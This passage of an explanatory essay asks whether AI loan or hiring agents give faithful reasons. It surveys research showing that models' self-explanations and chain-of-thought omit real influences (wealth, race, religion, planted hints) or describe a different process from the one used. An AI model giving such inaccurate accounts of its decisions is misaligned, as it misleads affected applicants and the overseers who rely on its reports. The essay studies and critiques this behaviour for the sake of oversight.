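Omissions mislead when the reader will draw a false conclusion from them. Matton and colleagues take an explanation that cites the candidates' traits and doesn't mention gender to imply that gender had no influence, as most readers would. A letter that gives income as "the reason" similarly implies that nothing else mattered much. Calling income one of several factors would imply less, but an effect of 2 points wouldn't support even that. The lender can leave out a factor that moves the refusal rate by 3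 points, but not one that moves it by 55.

### People rationalise too

A lender might object that human underwriters could not pass this test either. Nisbett and Wilson (1977) collected a good deal of evidence for that view in *Telling More Than We Can Know*. In one study, 52 passers-by judged the quality of four identical pairs of nylon stockings laid out in a row. They preferred the right-most pair to the left-most by almost four to one, but nobody mentioned position as a reason.

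Another study, by Nisbett and Bellows, is much closer to the loan case. Women read a long file about an applicant for a job as a counsellor at a crisis centre. The experimenters varied five factors, including whether the applicant was attractive, whether she had excellent academic credentials, and whether she had spilled coffee during the interview. The readers rated her on four qualities and then said how each factor had influenced each rating. Their accounts correlated with the actual effects at 0.94 for intelligence, −0.31 for how much they liked her, 0.14 for how sympathetic she would be, and 0.11 for how flexible she would be.

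A separate group, who never saw the file, guessed how such factors would influence somebody. Their guesses closely matched the readers' accounts of how the factors had influenced them, with correlations between 0.77 and 0.99. Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people mostly explain their judgments by asking what would plausibly cause such a judgment, and that they are right when the plausible cause happens to be the real one. Similarly, a language model might write "income too low" because that reason usually follows the word "refuse".

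The evidence has limits, several of which Nisbett and Wilson acknowledged. They deliberately looked for situations in which people would get the causes wrong. Some shoppers may have denied the effect of position because they didn't want to look foolish. Critics later reanalysed the job-application study and argued that the readers did have some access to their own reasons. Nisbett and Wilson also reviewed research on clinical psychologists and stockbrokers, whose accounts of how they weighed different factors were at least partly accurate. This was probably because they had been taught explicit rules in training. An underwriter who works from a written lending policy may be more like the stockbrokers than the shoppers.

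In *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005) devised a way to detect when people give reasons that could not be right. They showed 120 participants 15 pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face in each pair was more attractive. For three of the pairs, the experimenter used a card trick to hand over the rejected face and asked the participant to explain the choice. Participants noticed the swap immediately in 13% of the 354 such trials, and in no more than 26% counting every later sign of detection.

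People explained choices they hadn't made with as much confidence, detail and emotion as choices they had made. Some cited features that only the rejected face had, while others described the face they had originally chosen. Johansson told the British Psychological Society's Research Digest that interviews afterwards confirmed that participants had not simply been afraid to speak up.

The researchers called this effect choice blindness, and it also occurs with choices other than faces. Hall et al. (2010), in *Magic at the Marketplace*, swapped jams and teas that shoppers had just chosen, and the shoppers detected no more than a third of the swaps. *Choice blindness in financial decision making* applied the method to investments and pensions. These experiments show that people will defend a choice they never made, but not that their reasons for their real choices are false. Choosing a jam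 is also a low-stakes decision, and an underwriter, unlike the shoppers, has a file to consult.

### Whether models should meet a higher standard

One can argue from this evidence that it would be unfair, or at least inconsistent, to reject a language model's account because it may be a rationalisation, since courts, employers and customers accept people's accounts of their own decisions even though those are often rationalisations.

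The second premise is only partly true. Under US credit law, a lender's stated reasons must be accurate whether a loan officer or a formula made the decision. Bringas Colmenarejo and colleagues note that the reasons public authorities in the EU give for administrative decisions must reflect the real reasons and motives. These standards exist even though people often fail to meet them without anyone noticing. Three further replies are based on differences between people and models.

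One real advantage of human reason-giving is that a person's reasons can bind their later conduct. If an underwriter refuses a loan because the instalment exceeds a sixth of income, colleagues can hold that reason against her when she approves a similar application the next week. Even if the reason was a rationalisation when she gave it, it may come to govern her later decisions. That doesn't help the first applicant, who in that case still got a false explanation, and plenty of people change their reasons from one day to the next. A language model carries nothing over from one application to the next unless the software stores it, but a lender could largely reproduce the advantage by writing the stated reason into its policy and enforcing it with ordinary code.

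Questioning an underwriter can reveal valuable facts, such as that she never opened the bank statements or that she misread a figure, but it is a poor way to discover an influence she isn't aware of. When the interviewers asked the shoppers whether position had influenced them, virtually all of them denied it. Nisbett and Wilson also cite research by Latané and Darley on why people are less likely to help a stranger when others are present. Latané and Darley asked participants about this influence in every way they could think of, and participants kept denying it.

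The comparison with human underwriters favours a stricter standard for models. Nobody can give an underwriter the same file 300 times with small changes, because she would remember it. The lender can do this with an agent if it still has access to the same version of the model. It is reasonable to excuse people from a test that nobody can carry out on them, but that reason does not apply to the lender's agent.

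The most persuasive reply is that an agent applies the same tendency to every file. An underwriter with an odd dislike of people who move house affects only the applications she handles, and her colleagues may not share it. If 2,000 applicants a year have files like this one, an effect of 55 percentage points means about 1,100 additional refusals, and each of those applicants may receive a letter citing income. Other lenders may rent the same model, so applying elsewhere won't necessarily help.

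Human errors are not fully independent either. The shoppers favoured the same end of the table, and strangers could predict the wrong reasons that the job-application readers would give. A whole profession can share a prejudice and a polite way of describing it. An error in a single model is also easier to find and correct than the habits of forty underwriters. But somebody has to look for it, and applicants cannot find it from their own letters, because each sees only one plausible sentence about their own income. Only the lender holds all 2,000 files and can rerun them.

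## Explanations a model gives after it has decided

Asking the agent for its reasons takes one line of text and is faster and less expensive than rerunning 2,000 files. A self-explanation is a language model's account of its own decision, written after it has decided. The sentence about low income in the lender's letter is a self-explanation, because the model wrote it after the word "refuse".

In an early study, *Are self-explanations from Large Language Models faithful?*, Madsen, Chandar and Reddy (2024) found that faithfulness depended on the kind of explanation, the model and the task. They concluded that people should not trust self-explanations in general. Later experiments clarify why these explanations go wrong, and some have found conditions under which models describe their own behaviour quite accurately.

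### What happens when somebody asks why

Suppose the applicant complains, and an employee of the lender types "Why did you refuse this application?" into the agent. The software adds the question to the end of the stored text of the case, which includes the instructions, the documents, the calculator's €1,900, the word "refuse" and the sentence about income. It sends all of this to the model, which continues the text token by token as before. The model has no separate list of reasons to draw on, so its answer is a likely continuation of a text in which a lender has refused a loan and somebody asks why.

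The model can still draw on its earlier processing, and it does so through attention. From each token's activations it computes three lists of numbers, called a query ($q$), a key ($k$) and a value ($v$). The standard formula, which Atakishiyev and colleagues give for a whole text at once, comes to this for a single token $n$:

$$z_n=\sum_{j\le n} a_{nj}\,v_j \qquad\text{with}\qquad a_{nj}=\frac{e^{\,q_n\cdot k_j/\sqrt d}}{\sum_{i\le n}e^{\,q_n\cdot k_i/\sqrt d}}$$

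Here $d$ is the length of the queries and keys. The result $z_n$ is a weighted average of the values, and token $j$ gets a large weight if its key matches the query of token $n$. In models that generate text, the sums cover only the token itself and the tokens before it.

Adding a question at the end doesn't change the activations for the earlier text. Software often keeps the keys and values in memory to avoid recomputing them. If it has deleted them, the same version of the model can recompute practically the same numbers from the same text. The activations that led to "refuse" are thus available while the model writes its explanation, so it is wrong to say that a model has no access at all to how it decided.

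But the access is incomplete. Separate software uses the final scores to pick the token and makes any random draw. The model cannot access those scores when it produces later tokens, and the text contains the same word whether "refuse" had a probability of 51% or 99%. The model also has no result for the file without the address changes, unless somebody has run that version and added the result to the text. Even if the activations reflect the influence of the addresses, the model may not use that information in its answer.

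A different model has even less information about why the loan was refused. If the vendor has replaced the model since the refusal, the new version receives the same text but computes its own activations, which might have led it to approve the loan. It can explain the refusal only from the file, without the original model's activations. The same is true if the lender uses a cheaper model to write its letters. A newer model may well be better at analysing credit files, which would make its explanation more plausible but not more faithful. Even the original version loses this information if the employee pastes a short summary into a new conversation, because the model then has neither the documents nor the activations they produced.

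The lender could adapt the card trick from the choice-blindness experiments by changing "refuse" to "approve" in the stored text, deleting the sentence about income, and asking the model why it approved the loan. If the model wrote a confident case for approval, that would show how readily it produces reasons for whichever decision is in the text, though it wouldn't prove that its reason for the refusal was false.

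### A correct sum and an incorrect account of it

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) compared a model's explanation of its own answer with a trace of its internal computation. The researchers, who worked at Anthropic, studied the company's Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model released in 2024. They asked it for 36 + 59 and told it to answer in one word, so it could not write out any working. It correctly answered 95.

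The trace showed two processes running in parallel. One estimated the answer at roughly 92, using features for adding a number near 36 to a number near 60. The other determined that the last digit must be 5, using a feature that responds when one number ends in 6 and the other in 9. Combining the two results gave 95.

When asked how it got the answer, the model described the method schools teach: add 6 and 9 to get 15, carry the 1, then add the tens. Lindsey and colleagues traced the computation again with this question and answer included, and found the same features as before. They suggest that a model learns to explain by imitating explanations in its training text, but learns to add through a different process, the adjustment of its parameters. The same could easily happen with loans. A model may have learned from thousands of texts that lenders refuse people with low incomes, and separately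 have acquired a tendency to count address changes against applicants.

This is one example from one model. Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their tracing method gives satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they try, and they chose to present cases where it worked. The method also traces a simplified copy of the model, so they check their main results by intervening in the original model.

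The example is also weaker evidence against self-explanations than it first appears, because the model named the right factors even though it described the wrong mechanism. Both numbers mattered, and changing 59 to 58 should lower the answer by one, as the school method implies. An explanation of the refusal could likewise be right about the facts that mattered and wrong about the computation. Checking whether it is right about the facts requires changing them and seeing whether the decision changes.

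### Cited reasons and measured effects

Matton and colleagues, whose nurse example appeared earlier, carried out such tests on two sets of questions. Their measure of how far a changed factor shifts the answers is the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

$$D=\sum_y P(y\mid \text{changed})\,\ln\frac{P(y\mid \text{changed})}{P(y\mid \text{original})}$$

The divergence is zero if the distribution of answers stays the same, and grows as the new distribution differs more from the old one. In the invented loan case, refusals fell from 90% to 35% without the address changes, a divergence of 0.89. With a higher income, they fell only to 88%, a divergence of 0.002.

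The first set had 30 questions adapted from a test for social bias. Each described two people in an ambiguous situation and asked the model to choose one of them or say that the answer was undetermined. The second had 30 questions from medical licensing exams, each about an imaginary patient. A helper model edited individual facts in each question, and the researchers collected 50 responses to every version. The table gives the faithfulness scores (the correlation between effects and citations). A score of 1 is perfect, and the brackets show the range that has a 90% probability of containing the true score, according to the researchers' statistical model.

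| Model | Social bias questions | Medical questions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.75 (0.42 to 1.00) | 0.50 (0.18 to 0.77) |
| GPT-4o | 0.56 (0.24 to 0.86) | 0.34 (0.05 to 0.65) |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.62 (0.28 to 0.91) | 0.30 (0.01 to 0.59) |

The explanations were therefore informative overall, but far from reliable. The ranges overlap too much to rank the models, but the results show no sign that the two more advanced models gave more faithful explanations than GPT-3.5.

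One of the bias questions described a rich man and a low-income man helping at a bake sale. The low-income man asked for help with measurements while the rich man checked the oven, and the question was which of them was generally incompetent. GPT-4o almost always answered that this could not be determined. Its explanations always mentioned what the men were doing, which had an effect of only 0.03 on its answers, but never mentioned their wealth, which had an effect of 0.64. When the researchers removed the references to wealth, the model often chose the man who had asked for help.

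Matton and colleagues interpret this as a hidden effect of safety training. The mention of wealth contributed to the model's refusal to choose, but its explanation cited only ambiguity. This outcome was harmless, even desirable. The same pattern would be a problem for a lender, whose model may have learned not to mention sensitive details in a file even when it reacts to them. GPT-3.5's behavior was less harmless. It was more than twice as likely to pick the man asking for help when he was described as rich, and its explanations didn't give wealth as a reason either.

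The medical questions show that omissions also occur outside sensitive subjects. In a case about a 19-year-old who had collapsed at cheerleading practice, Claude 3.5 Sonnet's choice of treatment depended most on her mental state on arrival, which had an effect of 0.32. Its explanations never mentioned her mental state but nearly always cited her vital signs and her refusal of further treatment, which each had an effect of 0.10 or less.

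Of the experiments discussed here, these come closest to decisions about people, particularly the nurse example, which imitates a hiring decision. But the people were fictional, and the models read a short paragraph about them rather than a file of bank statements. The prompts also asked for step-by-step reasoning, so some of the explanation could come before the answer. The scores therefore apply more to the reasons models write in general than to explanations written strictly after a decision. All three models are now old. Still, a prompt telling the models to avoid stereotypes did not make their explanations more faithful, and sometimes made them less so, which is discouraging for a lender that hopes to fix the problem with better instructions.

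### Reporting a learned preference

A model's explanation can be correct because the model has some information about itself, or because it gave the obvious reason and that happened to be the real one. In *Self-Interpretability*, Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025) separated these two cases by giving models preferences that nobody could guess.

They invented 100 characters, each of whom repeatedly chose between two options of one kind, such as condos, loans or holidays. The options differed in five attributes. For each character, the researchers drew five random weights $w_i$ between −100 and 100, and the character always chose the option with the higher total

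$$\sum_{i=1}^{5} w_i\,x_i$$

where $x_i$ is the option's value on attribute $i$. A character was as likely to prefer low ceilings as high ones. The researchers then trained GPT-4o and the smaller GPT-4o mini on 50 choices by each character, without ever showing the models the weights.

After this training, the choices the models made for the characters closely followed the intended weights. The researchers estimated the weights the models were actually using from 5,000 new choices, and separately asked the models how heavily they weighed each attribute, without showing them any of their choices. Reported and actual weights correlated at 0.54 for GPT-4o and 0.50 for GPT-4o mini. Answers from versions that had not learned the preferences correlated with the same weights at only 0.10 and −0.01, so common sense cannot explain the result.

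Training made the models' reports more accurate. After the researchers trained the models on correct reports for half of the characters, the correlations for the other half rose to 0.74 and 0.75. The correlations also rose for 100 new characters for whom the models had learned no special preferences, from 0.46 to 0.71 and from 0.40 to 0.70. Plunkett and colleagues note that the best comparable figure for people is about 0.80.

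This is good evidence that a self-explanation can contain real information about how a model weighs things. Plunkett and colleagues leave open whether the models got this information by examining their own processing. Learning to choose according to certain weights may also have taught the models to describe those weights without such examination. The lender need not care how the models produce the reports if the reports are accurate.

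The accuracy of a model's reports about its decisions should be a greater concern. A correlation of 0.75 means that the reported weights account for about 56% of the variation in the actual ones, so a report could still badly misstate the weight of an attribute. The reports also describe a general tendency across many choices, whereas the applicant asks about one refusal. And although some of the choices involved loans, the models were choosing a loan for a fictional customer rather than deciding whether a person should get one.

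### Predicting what a missing fact would have changed

The lender could more usefully ask whether the decision would have been different without the address changes. Li, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, trained models to answer such questions. They added a hint such as "Hint: A" to multiple-choice questions on general knowledge, and ran the model Qwen3-8B with and without it. The hint pointed to a randomly chosen option and changed the answer in roughly half the cases. They then trained a copy of the model to predict whether removing the hint would change the answer, and what the new answer would be.

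The trained copy got both parts right 83.4% of the time, while a different model, Llama-3.1-8B, reached 58.1% after the same training. This gap suggests that a model can predict its own behaviour better than another model can after learning from examples of it. The researchers found the same advantage when they trained models to describe their internal features and to predict the effects of altering their activations.

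Without this training, Qwen3-8B got both parts right 8.9% of the time. It predicted a change in 8.6% of cases. When the hint had no effect, it nearly always correctly predicted that the answer would stay the same, but when the hint did matter, it predicted the new answer correctly about 10% of the time. An untrained model's statement that some fact made no difference may therefore be very weak evidence. If the lender asks its agent whether the address changes affected the refusal and the agent answers "no", that could be the answer it usually gives.

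Li and colleagues tested quiz questions, not decisions about people. Their hints had a fixed form and always appeared in the same place, whereas the facts that matter in a loan file are scattered through it and expressed in many ways. A lender could train a copy of its own model in the same way, but it would first have to rerun many files with facts removed to get correct answers to train on.

### Influences that reach the explanation, and influences that don't

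Another way to test self-reports is to plant something in a model's activations and ask about it. Jack Lindsey did this in experiments that Anthropic presented in *Signs of introspection in large language models* (2025). Gurnee and colleagues used a variant in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (July 2026), a larger study mainly of Claude Sonnet 4.5. They told the model that somebody might have implanted a thought and asked it to report what it detected. When they injected an internal pattern associated with "lightning", the model reported lightning, and it identified the injected concept in most trials.

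They also tested the model with nothing injected. When they began its answer with a claim to have detected a thought, its most likely next word was "elephant". The pattern for "elephant" was already active while the model processed the question, but nobody had implanted it. The model named a thought because that was the likely way to continue the claim. The lender's question to its agent has a similar effect, since a text that contains a refusal and the question "why?" is likely to continue with a reason.

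The main finding of Gurnee and colleagues is that a model's reports of its internal states depend heavily on a small part of its activity, which they call verbalizable representations. Each of these is a pattern of activations that, on average, makes the model more likely to use a particular word later. In one experiment, the model silently chose an item, such as a sport, and then named it. The researchers split the internal representation of another item into a verbalizable part and a remainder, and swapped in one or the other at equal strength. The verbalizable part brought the new item into the model's five most likely answers in 59% of trials, compared with 5% for the remainder.

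Other processing can bypass these representations. The researchers gave the model a passage in Spanish and replaced its verbalizable representation of "Spanish" with that of "French". The model then answered "French" when asked to name the language, but still wrote fluent Spanish when asked to continue the passage. Information about the language reached the model's report and its behaviour by separate routes, and the intervention changed only the report. Similarly, the address changes could make a loan agent more likely to refuse an application without reaching the part of the processing that produces its explanation.

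How likely this is depends on how the language model decides to refuse a loan. According to Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), a summary of the study, removing the most active verbalizable representations left the model about as good as before at classifying the sentiment of a text and answering multiple-choice questions, but reduced its performance on multi-step reasoning almost to zero. An agent that reacts to the general impression of a file may be doing something close to sentiment classification, while one that compares the instalment with income after rent may depend much more on states it can report. Nobody can tell from an agent's explanations which way it decides.

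Some results are more encouraging. In a simple task where the model had to repeat or switch an earlier choice, swapping its verbalizable representations of "repeat" and "switch" reversed its decision, so reportable states did drive that decision. Asking can also make information reportable. The model used the length of a line to decide where to break the text, but no number appeared among its verbalizable representations. When the researchers asked for the length, numbers did appear there, and the model answered correctly. A specific question about the addresses might therefore reveal something a general request for reasons would miss.

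These experiments involved sports, languages and line lengths, not decisions about people, and Anthropic was studying its own models. The basic version of the method also detects only concepts that correspond to a single token, so "Spanish" is easier to find than "three changes of address in a short time".

### The self-explanation as a hypothesis

A controller may treat a self-explanation as a hypothesis about the decision and test it by changing the file and rerunning the agent. The invented sentence about income failed that test. If it had passed, the lender would have had much better grounds for sending it than the model's own explanation alone.

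Self-explanations are an easy source of hypotheses. The lender can ask for the reason 20 times, collect every factor in the answers, and then ask directly about facts the answers leave out. For example, the lender can ask whether the address changes counted against the applicant. It should test them whatever the answer is, but test them first if the answer is yes. The list of factors to test must also include facts missing from all the explanations, because GPT-4o's explanations in the bake-sale question never mentioned the factor with the largest effect.

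An explanation still needs testing even if the model gives it repeatedly. GPT-4o cited the men's activities every time, although they had almost no effect on its answer. Agreement from a second model is also weak evidence, since both models have learned what lenders usually write. If the vendor has withdrawn the version that made the decision, the lender may no longer be able to test the explanation. It can then truthfully report what its agent wrote, but it has no good basis for presenting that as the reason for the refusal.

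Training might eventually make self-explanations accurate enough to reduce the amount of testing. Li and colleagues still think users must check them with more rigorous methods when the stakes are high, and their own results support this. If a trained copy of the lender's model predicted the effect of removing a fact as well as theirs did on quiz questions, it would be wrong on one file in six. That is about 330 of 2,000 refused applicants, and the lender would have to rerun the files to find out which ones.

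## Reasoning a model writes before it decides

The model wrote its sentence about income after the word "refuse", so the sentence cannot have influenced the refusal. The lender could reverse that order by instructing the agent to reason first and then decide. The model would then write a chain of thought, the reasoning text that precedes its answer. Many recent models, which their developers call reasoning models, do this without instruction. If the lender has to explain the procedure "actually applied", text the model wrote while reaching its decision is a much better candidate than text it wrote afterwards.

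### How the text can affect the decision

The reasoning is added to the model's input, so attention can draw on both the reasoning and the file when the model writes "approve" or "refuse". A sentence such as "little is left after rent" can therefore raise the score of "refuse", whether it comes from a document or the model's own reasoning.

The file is still there too. If $x$ is the file and $c$ is a possible reasoning text, the probability of a refusal is

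$$P(\text{refuse}\mid x)=\sum_c P(c\mid x)\,P(\text{refuse}\mid x,c)$$

The first factor is the probability that the model writes this text about this file, and the second is the probability that it then refuses. A fact in the file can affect either factor. The three changes of address might lead the model to write a more negative text, or they might make a refusal more likely regardless of what the text contains.

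In the invented test of the agent, 90 of 100 runs ended in refusal with the address changes in the file, and 35 of 100 without them. Suppose that the model always calculates what the applicant has left after rent, then writes either that the instalment is "too heavy" and refuses, or that it is "manageable" and approves. It therefore writes "too heavy" in 90 runs with the address changes and in 35 without them. Swapping one phrase for the other reverses the decision, so the decision depends entirely on the text. But the text never mentions the address changes, even though they add 55 refusals.

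A decision can depend on the reasoning a model writes even when that reasoning leaves out other factors that affected the decision. The written reasoning can also have no effect on the decision. A model might discuss income, rent and addresses, then refuse the application based on the file alone, as it would have done without writing anything. A lender that wants to pass the reasoning on as an explanation has to check for both failures.

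### Cutting and corrupting the reasoning

Researchers can test whether a model's answer depends on its written reasoning by altering that reasoning and checking whether the answer changes. Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) did this in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, using a model with 175 billion parameters and eight sets of multiple-choice questions. They collected 100 reasoning texts for each question, cut each text off after every sentence, and asked the model for its answer at that point. In another test, they inserted a mistake into the reasoning and let the model continue from there. One question stated that 30% of a population owned a television and 24% of those owned at least four. The model correctly multiplied the two and got 7.2%. When the researchers changed 24% to 20% in its reasoning, the model calculated 6% and chose a different option.

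How much the answer depended on the written reasoning varied widely by task. The reasoning changed the answer more than 60% of the time on algebra word problems, but less than 10% of the time on three sets of fairly easy science questions. Reasoning raised the model's score on the algebra problems from 28% to 43%, while the model got 96% of the easiest science questions right with or without it. But a model can also rely on its reasoning when it does almost as well without it. On a set of logic questions, reasoning barely improved the score, yet only the algebra answers depended more on the text.

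Lanham and colleagues point out that reasoning written before an answer may not have caused it. They found that on most of the tasks they studied, larger, more capable models relied less on their reasoning, which suggested that the problem might get worse.

Results for newer models are mixed. *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity*, a 2026 preprint, measures how often a single step of the reasoning is necessary for the answer. For general-purpose models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus, the figure was below 18%. For o4-mini, which OpenAI trained with reinforcement learning to reason, it was between 74% and 88% on five of six tasks, but only 24% on the sixth, a set of medical questions. That result is discouraging for the lender, since assessing a loan file is more like assessing a patient's case than doing arithmetic. However, a low figure doesn't prove that the reasoning as a whole has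 no effect on the answer, because if the model makes the same point in two sentences, deleting either one changes nothing.

Researchers can also add a reason instead of removing one. *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (2026) inserts an invented reason into a model's reasoning, then tests whether the model admits that this reason affected its answer. One such reason is that the model should leave Einstein out of an answer because pseudo-scientific groups have misused his name. The paper finds that the reasoning affects the models' answers, but the models don't acknowledge it.

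### Hints that the reasoning leaves out

To check whether a model's written reasoning mentions what influenced its answer, researchers need to know what the influence was, so they usually plant one themselves. In 2023, Turpin and colleagues took a collection of difficult reasoning tasks and added features that pointed towards a particular answer, such as a suggestion from a supposed expert or a pattern in the position of the right answers. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) reports that these features systematically influenced the models' answers without appearing in the reasoning.

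Chen and colleagues applied the method to reasoning models in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). They put six types of hint into multiple-choice questions and, when a hint changed the answer, checked whether the reasoning acknowledged it. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning did so 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1's 39%. Reasoning that left out the hint was longer than reasoning that mentioned it, so a long and thorough chain of thought is not evidence that the model has disclosed what influenced its answer.

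Young repeated the experiment on 12 open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. He asked each model 498 questions with and without hints, and the hints changed 10,276 answers. The table compares some of his disclosure rates with the earlier ones.

| Model | Chen and colleagues (2025) | Young (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 25% | – |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 39% | 74.8% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale | – | 89.9% |
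| GPT-OSS-120B | – | 84.9% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | – | 68.3% |
| QwQ-32B | – | 56.3% |
| Seed-1.6-Flash | – | 39.7% |

DeepSeek-R1's acknowledgment rate almost doubled between the two studies. Young suggests that his hints were more explicit, that the provider may have updated the model, and that his judge (another language model) accepted a broader range of acknowledgments. The scoring method alone can change the rate substantially. For Qwen3.5-27B, a second method gave 98.9% instead of 68.3% on the same texts. The rates are therefore rough estimates of how common the problem is and shouldn't be used to pick a supplier. Model size did not predict the rate either.

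Models acknowledged some kinds of hint much more often than others. The rate was 79.4% for hints presented as coming from unauthorised access to the answer key, 53.9% for a professor's opinion, and 35.5% for the model's own earlier answer. Details in a loan file, such as three changes of address, rarely point to a decision as directly as these hints point to an answer, so the quiz results don't show how often a model would acknowledge the details that influenced a loan decision.

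### Whether an omission makes the reasoning unfaithful

Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, argue that researchers have read too much into these tests. A short text can't record everything that happens in a model, so a missing hint may only show that the text is incomplete. They reproduced the usual result on three small models, with at least 80% of the reasoning texts failing the hint test. Then they replaced those texts with three dots. In many of their set-ups the answer changed in more than 20% of cases, and in one it changed in 60%, so a good part of the reasoning that had failed the test still affected the answer. They also found that a hint could act partly through the reasoning even when the reasoning didn't mention it, much as the addresses do in the invented example.

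Their other argument rests on repetition. If a model leaves out a hint merely because it has to be selective, it should mention the hint in some of its attempts. They generated 128 reasoning texts per question and estimated the chance that at least one of $k$ texts would mention the hint:

$$1-\frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}$$

Here $n$ is the number of texts that ended in the hinted answer, and $c$ is the number of those that mentioned the hint. When the hint was a professor's opinion, one model reached nearly 90% with 16 texts, while the other two stayed below 50%. The texts hardly ever mentioned hints hidden in the formatting or in data tags, however many the models generated.

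The 90% is less impressive than it looks, because a model that mentioned the hint in only 13% of its texts would have about an 89% chance of mentioning it at least once in 16 independent attempts. The applicant's refusal came with one text, so the relevant figure for the applicant is the chance that a single text mentions the hint.

Zaman and Srivastava are right that an omission doesn't make the rest of the text false. But whether an explanation is unfaithful or only incomplete matters less to a lender than to a researcher, because an explanation that leaves out a factor worth 55 percentage points will mislead the applicant either way. Zaman and Srivastava's results suggest that a lender can find factors to test in repeated reasoning texts, as it can in repeated self-explanations.

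### Contradictions without any hint

In *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025) looked for unfaithful reasoning in ordinary questions, without artificial planted hints. They wrote 4,834 pairs of questions with the order reversed, such as whether film A came out later than film B and whether film B came out later than film A. The correct answer to one question in each pair is yes, and to the other no. They asked each question ten times and flagged a pair if the model did much worse on one version and its errors matched a general leaning towards yes or no on questions of that type.

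Researchers asked Gemini 2.5 Flash, for example, whether the Ajay River in India lies south of the Salar de Arizaro, a salt flat in Argentina. The model wrote that India is in the Northern Hemisphere and Argentina in the Southern, and correctly answered no. When asked whether the salt flat lies south of the river, it wrote that places on different continents aren't south of each other in any practical sense, and again answered no. Each argument looks passable alone, but the two answers contradict each other. Other models changed the facts between answers, for instance by giving the same film two different release dates.

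The rates were mostly low. GPT-4o-mini had the highest, at 13.49% of pairs, while DeepSeek-R1 had 0.37% and Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended thinking had 0.04%, or two pairs. This 0.04% isn't comparable to the same model's 25% disclosure rate in the hint test, because Chen and colleagues counted only answers that a hint had changed, whereas Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues counted all pairs, including the great majority in which nothing skewed the model's answers. Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues also haven't settled what causes the contradictions. The wording of a question may affect which facts a model recalls, so that wrong facts lead to a wrong answer. As evidence against this explanation, they could partly detect the leaning in the model's activations before it had written any reasoning.

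Lending decisions leave much more room for this kind of switching than geography questions do, because nobody can look up whether €480 a month is enough to live on after rent and the loan instalment. An agent could call that amount adequate for one applicant and inadequate for the next, and both texts would seem reasonable.

### What the models wrote about job candidates

In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) instructed language models to act as a screening agent and decide whether to interview a candidate. They used 111 real résumés from information technology and changed the names so that the same résumé seemed to come from a Black or a White candidate, and from a man or a woman. Every prompt also included one of four warnings against bias, ranging from a short reminder of discrimination law to a detailed fairness framework.

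In a simple set-up, these warnings worked. Four open models had interview rates that differed between groups by less than 2 percentage points. Karvonen and Marks then added realistic details such as the company's name, its location and a description of its culture from its careers page. With Meta's description, the gap for one of the open models, Mistral Small 24B, rose from 2 points to 11. GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash, answering only yes or no, showed racial gaps of 6 to 9 points. The main reported result is a gap of up to 12 points, though it reached 15 for particular combinations of model, context and warning.

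Whenever a gap appeared, it favoured Black candidates over White ones and women over men, though the gender gaps were generally smaller. Karvonen and Marks suspected that Meta's remarks about diversity were responsible, but the gaps stayed about the same size when they deleted those remarks. The models also reacted to indirect signs of race. Candidates had better chances when their résumés listed membership of an alumni network at Howard University or Morehouse College, both historically Black institutions, rather than at Georgetown or Emory. Removing only the names from résumés would not prevent this.

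Asking the commercial models to reason before answering made the racial gap disappear, but it came back when the prompt also told them to accept only the top 10% of candidates. Karvonen and Marks searched the reasoning for words about race and gender in the conditions where the models were biased, and also had GPT-4o read it. They found no mention of either.

They then examined Claude 4 Sonnet, using its built-in reasoning, in a setting where it selected Black and female candidates for interviews 10 to 11 percentage points more often. For 63 résumés, the decision changed when only the demographic signal did, and none of the reasoning texts acknowledged this. A few of those changes could have been chance, since models sometimes reach different decisions on the same résumé, but chance would not explain why the changes consistently favoured the same groups.

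A rejected candidate who obtained this reasoning would read about skills and experience, and would probably try to argue about them. An employer that read every text would not learn about the unmentioned influence either. The study's acknowledged limits are that it did not cover a whole hiring process, most prompts lacked a detailed job description, and it compared only two racial groups and two genders. The models are also from 2025 or earlier. But developers have worked on the unmentioned influence for years, and every prompt expressly forbade it, so models would probably be at least as likely to omit something like a change of address.

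### Loan applications

Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026), in *Biases in the Blind Spot*, extended this kind of test to loans and university admissions, and had a language model propose the factors. For each factor, they made two versions of an application, with and without it. They reported a factor as an unmentioned influence if it significantly changed a model's decisions and the reasoning cited it in no more than 30% of the cases where the decision flipped. They ran seven models on 2,500 synthetic loan applications.

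Claude Sonnet 4 approved applicants from minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often, or about 92 extra approvals in 2,500 files. Its reasoning cited religion in 12.4% of the decisions that flipped when the applicant's stated religion changed. In one pair of files that differed only in a sentence about religious affiliation, the model treated the applicant's debt-to-income ratio as an insurmountable problem in one file and as outweighed by their creditworthiness in the other. Two Gemma models favoured applicants who seemed proficient in English by 3.5 and 4.8 percentage points, and those who wrote in a formal tone by 3.3 and 4.4 points.

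These effects are far smaller than the invented 55 points, and many other influences did appear in the reasoning. Grok 4.1 Fast discussed demographic details that other models didn't mention, sometimes calling them irrelevant to the loan. Such a remark doesn't show that the detail had no effect on the decision. Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues count it as a mention, so their method can miss a factor that a model calls irrelevant but uses anyway.

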